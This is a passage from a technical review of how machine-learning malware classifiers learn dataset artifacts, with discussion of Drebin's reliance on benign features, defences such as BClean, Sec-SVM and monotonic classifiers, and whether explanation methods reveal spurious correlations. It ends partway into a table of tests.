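Mohammed and Zhang think the classifier replaced one artifact with another. Based on their counts, though, the two features seem to have been nearly tied from the beginning. In the first mixture, a rule that calls a program benign if it has QQSV would be right 80.5% of the time. In the mixture with 40% packed benign programs, the certificate bytes occur in 61% of the unpacked benign programs. If that rate also holds in the first mixture, the same rule with certificate bytes would be right about 79% of the time. A small change in the data can therefore change which feature comes first, even if both were already useful.

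QQSV fits the definition of an artifact well. It separates unpacked programs built with Microsoft's compiler from packed programs, so it would separate malicious from benign software only in a dataset where nearly all the malware is packed and nearly all the benign software is not. Dambra and colleagues found a common packer or protector in only 22% of their malware, although their tools could recognise only known packers and protectors.

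None of the six mixtures contains unpacked malware, because the collection has none. In the first five, every unpacked program is benign, so a classifier can label unpacked programs benign without error. Testing on unpacked malware would show whether the classifier labels malware benign simply because its code is visible. In the sixth mixture, every program is packed, so packing cannot separate the classes. The certificate bytes still ranked highest there, so they are not just another sign of packing.

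Repeating each experiment five times gives less assurance than it seems to. The collection has exactly 4,396 unpacked benign programs, so all five runs of the first mixture used the same benign files. Mohammed and Zhang also trained XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, and report that it relied on the same kinds of features. But for the first mixture, the five importance scores they list for XGBoost match those for TabNet to three decimal places. That is unlikely for such different classifiers, so the table may contain a copying error. The two classifiers' scores do differ for the mixture with 40% packed benign programs, where certificate bytes score highest for both.

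They estimate that 85% to 90% of the important features were unrelated to malicious behaviour, but this share depends on how one sorts the features. They count short instruction sequences as behavioural, yet they call QQSV an artifact even though it is also a short instruction sequence.

Mohammed and Zhang repeated the analysis on EMBER and got stranger results. In one run, a measure of byte randomness had an importance of 1.0, and in another, the import of GetDC, a Windows drawing function, had the same importance. In a third, a count of web addresses had 0.77 and a byte frequency had 0.23. They conclude that the classifier depended almost entirely on one feature at a time.

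The surrogate tree offers a simpler explanation. Raff and colleagues give the usual way to score a split in a decision tree:

ΔG = G(t) − p_L × G(t_L) − p_R × G(t_R)

G measures how mixed the classes are in a group of programs, and p_L and p_R are the shares of programs that go left and right. A feature's importance is the sum of ΔG over its splits, with each split weighted by how many programs reach it. Many tools then rescale the scores to add up to 1, as 0.77 and 0.23 do.

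Suppose a tree has only one split, on a feature found in 300 of 500 benign programs and 200 of 500 malicious ones. The Gini impurity, G, falls only from 0.50 to 0.48, and the tree is right 60% of the time. The feature still has an importance of 1.0 after rescaling, because the tree uses no other feature. The scores on EMBER may therefore come from trees too small to imitate a classifier with more than 95% accuracy. We can't tell without knowing the size of each tree and how often it agreed with the classifier. EMBER is also not a fully independent check, because the original collection's notes, as mirrored on Ecosyste.ms, list EMBER as one of the collection's two sources.

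### Unused space in raw bytes

Perasso and colleagues found that slack bytes received roughly three to four times as large a share of the attribution in benign files as in malware. They concluded that MalConv and BBDNN might give too much weight to this unused space.

The benign files all came from one Windows 11 system folder. Both networks were already trained on EMBER, so this choice could not have affected what they learned, which is the usual problem with using Windows files as the benign class. It affects only the explanations. Windows system files may have unusually large gaps between sections, and a different set of benign programs might have given much smaller shares.

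The malware was more varied, with 30 programs from each of seven types, including ransomware and keyloggers, so the comparison is between one company's system files and malware from many authors. Code received similar shares in both classes. For MalConv, its share was 0.54 in benign files and 0.51 in malware, and for BBDNN it was 0.48 and 0.55. So the networks still used the code in benign files, even though slack bytes received more attention there.

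These numbers don't show which kind of feature slack bytes are. The shares are unsigned, so they don't even show that slack bytes counted towards benign. Perasso and colleagues plot the direction of MalConv's average attributions along the file, but they don't give signed totals for each region. If slack bytes do lower the score, they could be an artifact of EMBER or reflect a real difference in how people build benign programs and malware. A real difference would be useful for a while, but an attacker could imitate it by leaving more space between sections.

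### The dispute over certificates

Mohammed and Zhang call certificate bytes artifacts because they describe a program's publisher, not what the program does. On this view, a classifier that relies on certificate bytes has learned to recognise commercial software, much as a classifier trained on Windows files learned to recognise Microsoft's software.

The way researchers collect benign software may exaggerate how strongly a signature indicates that a program is benign. Packages that moderators have reviewed probably contain a larger share of signed programs than users' computers do, since many hobby projects and in-house tools are unsigned. If certificate bytes occur in 63.5% of the benign programs in the data but only 20% of those in use, and in 4.1% of malware in both, then the likelihood ratio of malware to benign software rises from 0.06 in the data to 0.2 in use. The bytes would still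 be strong evidence that a program is benign, but weaker than in the data. The classifier would also overestimate the risk from unsigned programs, because malware is 2.6 times as likely as benign software to lack the bytes in the data but would be only 1.2 times as likely in use.

The main argument for trusting signatures is that criminals have more trouble getting a valid certificate than honest companies do. If so, signed programs are less often malicious in actual use as well, and a signature is circumstantial evidence that a program is benign. Raff and colleagues found some support for this when they ranked header fields by their importance to Extra Trees trained on the partner's data, which was meant to resemble files on customers' machines. The size of the certificate table came second out of 115 features, with 42% of the importance of the top one. Certificates therefore seem to matter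 to a classifier even when the benign files don't come from a Windows folder.

That result is not conclusive either. The importance score does not show which class a feature favours, and the size of a certificate table does not show whether the signature is valid. If the partner treated signed files as safer when it labelled its data, the classifier may also have learned the labelling rule. Perasso and colleagues found no attribution in the overlay, where certificates are stored, but this is weak evidence that raw-byte networks ignore certificates. Both networks read only the beginning of a file, and most of the samples were longer, so the networks often could not have seen a certificate at the end.

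Specifying exactly what the classifier measures resolves much of the disagreement. A valid signature is hard to fake, but the classifiers that Mohammed and Zhang tested detected only short byte sequences, which an attacker can copy from any signed program. The copied signature would not match the new file, but the sequences would still be present. If attackers added these sequences to 63.5% of malware, the sequences' likelihood ratio would rise from 0.06 to 1. The sequences are therefore evidence that attackers can copy. The experiments don't justify calling them artifacts, because Mohammed and Zhang did not test whether they fail as evidence on the programs people actually use.

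Some certificate bytes could still be artifacts. When 20% of the benign programs were packed, the top feature in one XGBoost run was the text "oratio", probably from the word "Corporation". Counting the publishers of the files that contain this text would show where it comes from. It may mark commercial software in general if it comes from hundreds of companies, but if most of it comes from "Microsoft Corporation", the classifier has again learned to recognise one publisher.

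## Detecting malware by the benign features it lacks

When a classifier treats a feature as evidence that a program is benign, a program without that feature gets a higher malware score than it would with it. A classifier can therefore catch malware partly because the malware lacks benign features. Cao and colleagues argue that Drebin often works this way, which makes it "a benign app detector rather than a malware detector".

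### Drebin on apps from 2016 to 2019

The malware came from six collections that VirusTotal gives to academics. The benign apps came from AndroZoo and included only those that had appeared in Google Play and that no scanner flagged. The training set for Drebin's linear SVM had 13,126 apps from 2016 and 2017, and the test set had 9,426 apps from 2018 and 2019. Half of the apps in each set were malicious. Drebin reached 99% precision and 94% recall, for an F-measure (the harmonic mean of the two) of 96%.

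Cao and colleagues then compared how often the 200 most frequent features occurred in each class. Fifty-nine were more common in benign apps, and for almost half of those the gap was 30 to 50 percentage points. The login feature, a call found in 2% of malicious apps and 50% of benign ones, was the SVM's 12th strongest indicator that an app was benign. Most of the other 141 features were presumably more common in malware, so the SVM also had plenty of evidence of malware to learn from.

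### Why the malware lacked these features

Cao and colleagues explain the gap by the different aims of benign and malicious developers. Besides the login call, the features typical of benign apps included notifications, pop-up messages and logs for finding bugs. Malware authors usually want as little contact with the user as possible, though some want the user to log in again so they can try to steal the password. Malware authors also have little reason to improve an app once its harmful part works.

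If this is right, the features are evidence that an app is benign, but malware could copy them. Two other explanations also fit the data. The benign apps were much larger, averaging 9.1 to 13.0 megabytes depending on the year, compared with 3.0 to 5.3 for the malware, and larger apps tend to have more features of every kind. The benign apps also all came from Google Play, while the malware came from VirusTotal, so some of the features may indicate that an app came from Google Play rather than that it is benign.

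In an earlier abstract, Cao and colleagues wrote that malware in practice is often larger than in academic datasets and behaves more like benign apps, so the gap in their own data may be partly an artifact of the dataset. Comparing apps of similar size from the same store would help separate the explanations, but they report no such comparison.

### What happened when malware gained benign features

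Cao and colleagues measured how much Drebin relied on missing features by adding some of those features to malware and running the classifier again. Adding the login call alone changed the verdict for 127 (2.9%) of the 4,404 malicious apps Drebin had detected. They then combined each malicious test app with a randomly chosen benign one, which added 39 features on average. Recall fell from 94% to 67%, although every combined app still had all the malware's features.

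In another test, they modified malware by adding features common in benign apps, a few at a time, while holding the false-positive rate at 1%. Recall dropped to 50% after 24 features. The malware came from the training set, so Drebin missed even apps it had been trained on.

These results show that Drebin relied heavily on benign evidence, but "benign app detector" is too strong a description. Adding a whole benign app to the malware lowered recall from 94% to 67%, so about 71% of the original detections survived. The other three in ten had depended on the malware having few benign features. Cao and colleagues left it to future work to separate malware that Drebin caught because it resembled other malware from malware caught because it lacked benign features.

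### Why adding features matters more than removing them

Warnecke and colleagues found that switching off a benign app's features seldom made it look malicious, which seems to conflict with these results. A small linear classifier shows how both can be true. Suppose the bias is −1, each malicious feature has a weight of +1, and each benign feature has a weight of −0.5. An app with m malicious and n benign features then scores

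f = −1 + m − 0.5n

and counts as malware if f ≥ 0.

| App | m | n | Score | Change | New score | New verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary benign app | 0 | 4 | −3 | remove all 4 benign features | −1 | benign |
| Benign app with one suspicious feature | 1 | 2 | −1 | remove both benign features | 0 | malware |
| Malware with two malicious features | 2 | 0 | +1 | add 3 benign features | −0.5 | benign |
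| Malware with four malicious features | 4 | 0 | +3 | add 3 benign features | +1.5 | malware |

The ordinary benign app has no malicious features, so the negative bias alone is enough to classify it as benign. Its four benign features move it further from the decision boundary but don't change the verdict. In malware, the same features can cancel out malicious evidence. They decide the verdict only when there is such evidence to cancel, as in the second and third rows.

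An explanation that compares each app with an empty one would still list the ordinary app's four benign features, but it would not list the missing features that determine the classification in the third row.

With a bias of +1, the classifier would be a benign app detector in the strict sense. It would flag an empty app, and it would classify the ordinary benign app as malware if two of its four benign features were removed. Warnecke and colleagues' results suggest that Drebin+ seldom behaved this way. But Drebin+ is a neural network trained on data that were 96% benign, while Cao and colleagues trained their SVM on equal numbers of benign and malicious apps, and it may have had a higher bias. Removing benign features from the benign apps in their test set would show whether the SVM was a benign app detector in this sense.

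### Shrinking benign features

The remedy that Cao and colleagues propose, BClean, changes the data and leaves the training method alone. Let #B and #M be the numbers of benign and malicious training apps that have a feature, and let v be the feature's value in an app, 0 or 1. BClean replaces v with

v / (#B − #M) if #B > #M, and leaves v unchanged otherwise.

The training set had 6,563 apps in each class, so the login feature occurred in about 3,280 benign apps and 130 malicious ones. When the feature is present, its value drops from 1 to about 1/3,150, or 0.0003.

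An SVM could undo this by making the weight 3,150 times larger, but training penalises the sum of the squared weights. To contribute −0.5 to the score, the original feature needs a weight of −0.5, which adds 0.25 to that sum. The shrunken feature would need about −1,575, which would add almost 2.5 million. Training therefore separates the classes mainly with features that kept their full size. The login feature fell from 12th to 7,716th among the benign features.

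| Recall | Original test apps | Malware combined with a benign app |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 94% | 67% |
| Drebin with IDF | 95% | 63% |
| Drebin with BClean | 93% | 88% |

Inverse document frequency (IDF) is a standard way to give less importance to features that many programs have. It ignores whether a program is malicious or benign, which is probably why it didn't help. The login feature occurs in only about a quarter of all the training apps, so IDF barely reduces its importance.

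With BClean, Drebin lost one percentage point of recall on the original apps and kept its precision of 99%. Drebin had therefore relied on common benign features, though it did not need most of them, at least on this dataset.

BClean did not remove all benign evidence. When Cao and colleagues added common benign features a few at a time, recall stayed above 80% until they had added 108, then fell below 50% at about 140. Two properties of the formula may explain this. It divides by a difference in counts, so a feature found in only one benign app keeps its full value. It also leaves out features that are more common in malware, although an SVM can use these as benign evidence too, as it did with RECEIVE_SMS in the work of Melis and colleagues.

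The same formula can shrink the values of features that barely separate the classes. A feature found in 100 benign apps and no malware gets a value of 1/100, and so does one found in 6,100 benign and 6,000 malicious apps.

Cao and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary. It covers one classifier and one dataset, and the equal numbers of malicious and benign apps make the precision look better than it would be in use. A precision of 99% and a recall of 94% imply a false-positive rate of about 0.95%. If only 1 app in 100 were malicious, about half of the apps Drebin flagged would be benign.

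### Spreading the evidence over more features

Another approach keeps benign evidence but limits how much any single feature can count. In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) used Drebin data to train Sec-SVM, an SVM with an upper and a lower bound on every weight. If no weight is larger than 0.5 in absolute value, changing k features can move the score by at most 0.5k. The largest weight was about 0.5 in Sec-SVM and 2.5 in the ordinary SVM.

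In a simulated attack, the attacker knew the classifier and changed the features most useful for evasion first. At a false-positive rate of 1%, changing two features reduced the ordinary SVM's detection rate to 60%, while reducing Sec-SVM's to the same level took fifteen changes. Without an attack, Sec-SVM detected only slightly less malware than the ordinary SVM.

The bounds force an attacker to change more features, but they can't guarantee detection if the attacker can change any number of them. In the small classifier above, if the benign weights were −0.1, the malware with two malicious features would need eleven benign features to pass, up from three. Demontis and colleagues acknowledge that after enough changes, a malicious app's features are almost the same as a benign app's, and then no training method can separate them.

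*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) reports a harder test, using 224,965 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2024, about 10% of them malicious. It simulated attackers who could add up to 100 pieces of code from benign apps. The attacker who knew the classifier evaded both Sec-SVM and the ordinary SVM every time.

In the study by Demontis and colleagues, the touchscreen feature, which Warnecke and colleagues called an artifact, was among the five features that the simulated attacker changed most often to evade the ordinary SVM. The attacker added the feature, so the SVM used it as evidence that an app was benign. It occurred in only 0.6% of the malware, so it cannot have been a constant that nearly every app in their data shared. Warnecke and colleagues, however, describe it as frequent in both classes of the Drebin data. Demontis and colleagues extracted the features with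 a modified version of Drebin, which may have recorded hardware features differently.

### Ruling out benign evidence

Fleshman and colleagues went further with their non-negative classifiers, in which no feature's presence can lower the malware score. This only requires setting every negative weight to zero after each training step. The weights of features typical of benign programs shrink to zero, but those programs still help set the bias, which determines how much malicious evidence a program needs before the classifier flags it.

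In a neural network, the non-negative constraint has to cover the weights in every layer. Herzog and colleagues applied it only to the last layer of Drebin's neural network, and the attacker who knew the network still evaded it every time, because added features could lower the activity of units in earlier layers. Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, starts from a fully constrained network and relaxes the constraint to regain accuracy.

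Non-negative networks are one kind of monotonic classifier. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, define the property for any classifier f:

if x_i ≤ x′_i for every feature i, then f(x) ≤ f(x′).

Someone who can only add features or raise their values can therefore never turn a malicious verdict into a benign one. Incer and colleagues imposed this rule on XGBoost's decision trees. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies it to logs of running programs, where a new line can never lower the estimated chance that the program is malicious.

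Test results mostly match the mathematics. Fleshman and colleagues added benign-looking content to 1,000 malicious files, and 95.4% of them evaded the ordinary MalConv, but only 0.6% evaded the non-negative version. Those few succeeded because of how MalConv handles short files. It fills the space after them with a padding symbol, and malicious files in the training data were smaller on average, so both versions had learned to treat padding as a weak sign of malware. Adding content replaced some of the padding and lowered the score. A classifier that can't use benign evidence can still learn to treat quirks of its dataset as evidence of malware.

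### Which features an attacker can only raise

The guarantee holds only if attackers cannot lower any feature value. Incer and colleagues therefore reviewed 13 categories of features for Windows programs and kept 8, including imported functions and file operations. They dropped others, such as network addresses, because an attacker can easily raise or lower their values.

Digital signatures were among the categories they kept. A monotonic classifier can use them if the feature is "has no valid signature", which an attacker cannot easily change from 1 to 0. A signed program then gets a lower score than the same program unsigned. Monotonic classifiers can thus use circumstantial evidence that software is benign, as long as attackers cannot easily add it.

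Microsoft is more cautious about signatures. The monotonic classifiers it has used in its Defender antivirus since late 2018 ignore certificates. Some attackers had posed as registered businesses to get trusted certificates, and the LockerGoga ransomware was signed with one. Whether a signature belongs in a monotonic classifier depends on how often attackers get trusted certificates this way.

The rule can fail badly with unsuitable features. EMBER's features include each byte value's share of the file, and adding other bytes lowers that share. Gimenez and colleagues ran eight attacks on neural networks that used these features. The ordinary network resisted all eight attacks on 82.0% of the malware tested, while the monotonic network did so on only 71.5%.

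They also chose 40 features that attackers would struggle to lower. With these features, the monotonic network resisted every attack, but so did the ordinary one. The constraint added a guarantee but no measured improvement in robustness, while the area under the ROC curve fell from 89.9% to 69.0%. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious program scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

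Gimenez and colleagues also argue that any classifier that resists a given set of changes can be rewritten as a monotonic classifier on transformed features. Their proof orders programs by the classifier's own output. The transformation can help in practice. If an attacker replaces one system call with an equivalent one, the first call's count falls and the second's rises, but their sum stays the same, so a monotonic classifier can use the sum. With EMBER's features, a network that learned such combinations from 1,033 examples of attacks resisted attacks 96.0% of the time. Its area under the curve was 93.0%, slightly above the ordinary network's 91.6%.

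### The cost in false alarms and missed malware

Without benign evidence, a classifier is more likely to misclassify benign programs that look suspicious. In the small classifier above, a benign app with one malicious and two benign features scored −1. If the benign weights become zero, it scores 0 and counts as malware. Lowering the bias to −1.5 removes this false positive, but the classifier then misses malware that has only one malicious feature and no benign ones. Removing benign evidence can therefore cause false positives or missed malware, depending on the threshold.

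Fleshman and colleagues' classifiers mostly missed more malware. The last column below is estimated from their precision and recall, assuming that half of the test files were malicious, which roughly fits the reported accuracies.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | Estimated false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 91.3% | 97.2% | 9.3% |
| MalConv, non-negative | 90.8% | 88.8% | 9.0% |
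| Byte n-grams | 92.6% | 98.7% | 7.9% |
| Byte n-grams, non-negative | 91.5% | 88.5% | 8.2% |

The false-positive rate barely changes, while the share of malware missed rises from 2.8% to 11.2% for MalConv and from 1.3% to 11.5% for the n-gram model. Fleshman and colleagues prefer missing more malware to raising more false alarms, because security companies want to avoid blocking their customers' legitimate programs. Incer and colleagues fixed the false-positive rate at 1%, so the loss in accuracy also appears as missed malware. Their monotonic classifier detected 62% of newer malware, about 13% less than an ordinary one.

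Microsoft runs monotonic classifiers alongside ordinary ones because, it reports, the monotonic ones detect less malware overall. The company says one of its monotonic classifiers blocks malware that nothing else caught on about 200,000 devices a month. It doesn't say how many benign programs this classifier blocks by mistake.

In the most recent comparison, Herzog and colleagues trained each classifier on apps from 2021, updated it every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and calculated its F-measure from July 2022 to December 2024. The scores below are for apps that no attacker had changed.

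| Classifier | Ordinary version | Monotonic version |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM (Drebin) | 30.5% | 23.6% |
| Boosted decision trees | 38.1% | 23.9% |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5% | 13.1% |
| MalSets | 48.1% | 38.4% |

The attacker who knew the classifier evaded the ordinary versions at least 96% of the time but never evaded the monotonic versions. MalSets, the paper's own design, turns the text of each feature into a list of numbers and keeps the highest value in each position across all of an app's features. Adding a feature can't lower these maximums, and the final layer has non-negative weights, so adding a feature can't lower the malware score. Because it works from text, MalSets can also use features that never occurred in training. In this dataset, 85% of the distinct features in the test period were new.

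All these scores are far below the 96% that Cao and colleagues measured for Drebin. The share of malware explains little of the difference, because Cao and colleagues' error rates would still give an F-measure of about 93% on data with 10% malware. Another difference is that Herzog and colleagues' malware and benign apps all come from Google Play, so a classifier cannot separate them by recognising the store. The accuracy of Cao and colleagues' classifier, and its reliance on benign features, may not carry over to such data.

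Some malware may be detectable only by the features it lacks. If a benign app has every feature of a malicious app, a monotonic classifier cannot flag the malicious one without flagging the benign one too. Herzog and colleagues appear to be counting such cases when they report a figure of 32% of the malware for classifiers that use 10,000 features, 14% for 100,000 features, and 3% for all features. The 3% may be too low, because many apps have a web address or component name that no other app has. Such a name makes an app's features unique without showing that the app is malicious.

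## What an explanation proves about what the classifier learned

Researchers who find an odd feature in an explanation often conclude that the classifier learned an artifact. Perasso and colleagues, for example, chose three parts of a Windows file that experts consider useless for detecting malware: the DOS header, the slack bytes and the overlay. They took any attribution other than zero in those parts as confirmation of a spurious correlation. An inference like this needs four premises, and researchers seldom state them all:

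1. The explanation is faithful, meaning that the classifier really uses the feature as the explanation indicates.
2. The classifier uses the feature in many programs, not just in the one explained.
3. The feature has no link to harm or to its absence.
4. The feature would stop separating malware from benign programs where people use the classifier.

Explanations can show only what the classifier uses. Even a perfect attribution cannot establish whether a feature is linked to harm or would fail in deployment, because those are facts about software.

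### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model relies on, and plausible if it makes sense to an analyst. *Position* (Li and Gadyatskaya, 2024) draws this distinction for malware detection, but calls plausibility "alignment with human explanations". An explanation can have either property without the other. If a network relies on slack bytes, an explanation that lists slack bytes is faithful but implausible. An explanation of the same network that instead lists a function for recording keystrokes might convince an analyst, but it would be unfaithful.

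An odd explanation can mean that the classifier uses odd features or that the explanation method described the classifier badly. Bhusal and colleagues warn against judging methods by numerical scores alone, because a method can score well and still give irrelevant features high importance. But if the classifier does use those features, the explanation is correct and the problem is in the classifier. Asking experts whether explanations look right can therefore penalize explanations that would expose an artifact.

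Li and Gadyatskaya knew of only one study in which an expert had assessed explanations of malware detection. That study, by Bhusal and colleagues, had a single participant. Li and Gadyatskaya also cite a study of diabetes care in which explanations persuaded people to follow advice even when it was wrong.

The main reason to doubt that an explanation is faithful is that different methods give different explanations, and some methods give inconsistent results even on their own. In earlier work, Li and Gadyatskaya tested five methods for explaining whole malware classifiers, and several had a stability score of zero. Researchers can still check an explanation without trusting the method by switching off the highlighted feature and running the classifier again, as in the test of descriptive accuracy. If the classifier's score doesn't change, it may still use the feature, because other features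 may carry the same information.

Another response is to build the explanation into the classifier, as Shreekumar and colleagues did with XSEC. A given model and file then always produce the same explanation, but that explanation can still list an artifact. Each learned pattern in XSEC selects features, and a neural network processes them before XSEC compares them with the pattern, so the explanation also does not show how much each feature contributed to the match.

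Even a faithful explanation describes only one trained network. *Toward Trustworthy Deep Learning in Security* found that retraining can change which parts of the input matter. Li and Gadyatskaya relate such disagreements to the Rashomon effect, in which different models can fit the same data equally well. Researchers should therefore explain several networks trained on a dataset before claiming that classifiers learn to use a feature from it.

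### From one program to many

Chen, Yagemann and Downing (2019), in *To believe or not to believe*, checked whether an explanation of one malicious file held for others. They recorded the code that Adobe Acrobat Reader executed while opening PDF files, and collected 1,249 benign recordings and 1,314 from a malware family called pdfka. A network trained on benign recordings predicted which block of code would run next. They drew each recording as an image, with white pixels for correct predictions and black for wrong ones. A second network classified these images with 100% accuracy on the test set, and LIME marked the pixels that supported each classification.

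For one malicious file, Chen and colleagues traced the marked pixels to a call that Reader had made several hundred times in a row while processing a TIFF image. That part of Reader has a well-known vulnerability. They then found the same pattern in every pdfka recording and in none of the benign ones. Because the benign files might have lacked TIFF images, they created several harmless PDFs that contained them, and none produced the pattern.

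These checks are good evidence that the pattern comes from the attack. They don't show that the network used it in every malicious file. Showing that would require explaining or altering the other recordings too.

Averages over many programs can also hide differences between malware and benign files. Perasso and colleagues score a network by subtracting the attribution share of the three supposedly useless regions from the share of the code. BBDNN's overall score is 0.25, but its average shares give a score of about 0.41 for malware and only 0.05 for benign files. On benign files, the code therefore received hardly more attribution than the other three regions together.

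A pattern can also be hard to see when it appears under many names, like the various certificate bytes in Mohammed and Zhang's runs. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) automates a similar search for patterns in sound. It cuts out the parts of recordings that explain a classifier's decisions, uses language models to describe each part in words, and extracts the concepts that recur. People can then judge whether a recurring concept is a shortcut.

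### Whether a feature has a link to harm

Analysts usually decide from experience whether a feature is relevant, but other features are useful too. Aonzo and colleagues used SHAP to rank groups of features by how much they mattered to a random forest and a neural network. Resources, meaning icons, menus and other data stored inside a program, ranked first for both models but last for human experts.

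Aonzo and colleagues inspected the files and found that malware tends to hide programs or large blocks of raw data among its resources, which suggests that the models had not simply learned an artifact. Experts could often classify files without this evidence. One of the malicious programs, a dropper (malware that installs other malware), hid content this way, but 96% of the experts who classified it correctly had not looked at its resources.

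Aonzo and colleagues also retrained both models on the seven groups of features that experts used most. For each of 13 programs, they then gave the models only the groups that a top expert had looked at. They filled in the missing features with the most common values, so part of the input did not come from the program itself. Each model classified 5 programs correctly, while the experts had classified all 13 correctly. This shows that the models perform badly when information is missing, but not that the experts' features are useless to them. In ordinary tests with all seven groups, the models' areas under the ROC curve were 0.95 and 0.97.

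Missing data may also explain why the models relied more on static features. Of the reports used for training, 83% lacked at least one kind of information about the running program, while static features were rarely missing. A model can therefore rely more on some features just because they are available more often, even if experts neglect them.

Experts can make the opposite mistake and accept a feature because it looks suspicious. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues trained networks on the system calls of 13,394 malicious and 5,772 benign Windows programs. For one malicious program, LIME highlighted calls related to cryptography and the web. Malware commonly uses these calls to contact its operators, but browsers make them too. Chen and colleagues took the result as a sign that their benign collection lacked some types of software. Part of a plausible feature's weight may therefore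 come from a gap in the benign class.

The benign verdict that Chen and colleagues examined was harder to interpret. A network that used the order of system calls reached 94% accuracy, but for one benign program, LIME highlighted large areas with frequent calls that search for files and look up functions. They thought these calls indicated neither class.

### Whether a feature would fail in use

An odd feature may keep working, as valid signatures probably do, so its oddness is weak evidence that it will fail. A fault in how researchers collected the data is better evidence. *Explainable AI for Android Malware Detection* (Liu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues, 2022) studied datasets whose malware and benign apps came from different years. Earlier researchers had often built such datasets because malware collections age while new benign apps are easy to download. One detector the paper lists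 used malware from 2011 to 2017 and benign apps from 2020.

Liu and colleagues collected 165,000 apps from 2010 to 2020 and tested three published malware detection methods. When the malware and benign apps came from different periods, the F-measure was as high as 99%, and the explanations showed that the models relied on features related to time. One possible example is GET_TASKS, a permission that Android has since deprecated. If old apps request it more often than new ones, it will separate old malware from new benign apps even if it has nothing to do with harm. This difference would not help a phone owner check new apps, because the malicious and benign ones date from the same period.

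### The INTERNET permission

The usual inference from an explanation to what the classifier learned can leave out a lot. For example, Warnecke and colleagues found that the INTERNET permission marked some apps as benign in Drebin+, and they called it an artifact, along with the touchscreen and LAUNCHER features.

Switching off the features that gradient-based methods ranked highest lowered Drebin+'s scores, which is some evidence that the explanation is faithful. But the test covered groups of features, and Warnecke and colleagues do not report switching off INTERNET alone. Comparing the app with an empty one may also have made the permission look more important than it was.

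INTERNET also mattered in more than one app, but it supported a benign verdict for some and, in Warnecke's later work, a malicious verdict for another.

The claim that INTERNET has no link to harm is wrong if taken literally, because spyware can use the permission to send stolen data to its operators. But this link would make INTERNET evidence of malice, so it does not explain why the permission supported benign verdicts. The way INTERNET combines with other features might explain this. In the invented data below, INTERNET is equally common in both classes overall, but its frequency differs between the classes among apps that can send text messages.

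| Apps | Malware with INTERNET | Benign apps with INTERNET | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With SEND_SMS | 500 of 500 | 40 of 50 | 1.25 |
| Without SEND_SMS | 450 of 500 | 910 of 950 | 0.94 |
| All | 950 of 1,000 | 950 of 1,000 | 1.00 |

A neural network could learn that the INTERNET permission is weak evidence that an app is malicious if the app also has SEND_SMS, and weak evidence that it is benign otherwise. Its explanations would then give INTERNET different signs in different apps, as Warnecke found. So a feature that is equally common in both classes can still help a classifier.

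We don't know whether INTERNET would fail in use. The pattern in the table would be an artifact if it came from a few harmless texting apps that happened to be in the collection. But if such apps generally work offline, the pattern would be real evidence, though weak and easy to copy. The published explanations of Drebin+ don't show which is the case, so they give reason to suspect that INTERNET is an artifact but don't prove it.

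### Finding artifacts that nobody suspected

An analyst who suspects that a classifier relies on the INTERNET permission knows what to look for in an explanation. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people who don't already suspect a particular signal. They added a hospital tag, a stripe or a blurred background to the training images of a single class. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

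To confirm that a model relied on a signal, they added the signal to images that the model had assigned to other classes. The model counted as relying on the signal if it then assigned more than 85% of these images to the class with the planted signal, and as normal if fewer than 10% moved for every signal and class. They then measured how similar explanations were, on a scale where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity and above 0.75 is high. The table shows the results for Integrated Gradients with the hospital tag, in models that estimate age from hand X-rays.

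| Explanations compared | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Model that relies on the tag, image with the tag; an ideal explanation that marks only the tag | 0.67 |
| Normal model, image with the tag; the same ideal explanation | 0.46 |
| Model that relies on the tag and normal model, images without the tag | 0.35 |

Someone who already knew about the tag and chose images containing it could use the explanations to confirm that a model relied on it. But explanations of the normal model also partly highlighted the tag, which could lead someone to conclude wrongly that this model relied on it too. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

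The last row is harder to interpret. A similarity of 0.35 is weak on Adebayo and colleagues' own scale, so the two models' explanations did differ, yet they conclude that explanations of images without the tag would not reveal the problem. The difference may be of little use to someone who has no normal model to compare with and does not know what the difference means.

They also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a model that relied on a planted signal, the median rating was 4 without explanations. With attributions it was 3, whether or not participants had heard about possible signals. It fell to 2 only when participants had heard about possible signals and saw results from TCAV, a method that tests for concepts the user names in advance.

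Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that these similarity scores are hard to interpret and cannot compare different types of explanation. They trained 100 models that relied on a planted signal and 100 that did not, then trained another classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of model had produced it. Given heatmaps for images of simple shapes, this classifier was right 80% of the time when the signal was a small square and 72% when it was noise, compared with 50% for guessing. For images that belonged to the affected class but lacked the square, it was right 84% of the time.

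So explanations can contain information about an unknown artifact, although Cardozo and colleagues say people often cannot see it. But their classifier had learned from 140 models whose reliance on the signal was known, while a malware analyst usually has one model and no such examples.

Both studies used images, and Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings extend to other data. INTERNET in a list of named features is easier to notice than a blurred background, but a statistic about byte values may not be. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still calls detecting spurious correlations a significant challenge for interpretability methods.

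One alternative is to begin with the data. *UNMASK* (2026), which deals with text classifiers, first looks for attributes linked to a label and then tests whether the model relies on them. Its definition of a spurious correlation is

P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y)

Here Y is the label and A is the attribute. This search can find a feature that no explanation has listed. But SEND_SMS also changes the probability that an app is malware, so the formula covers real evidence as well as artifacts, and someone still has to find out why an attribute is linked to the label.

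### Tests for a suspected artifact

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
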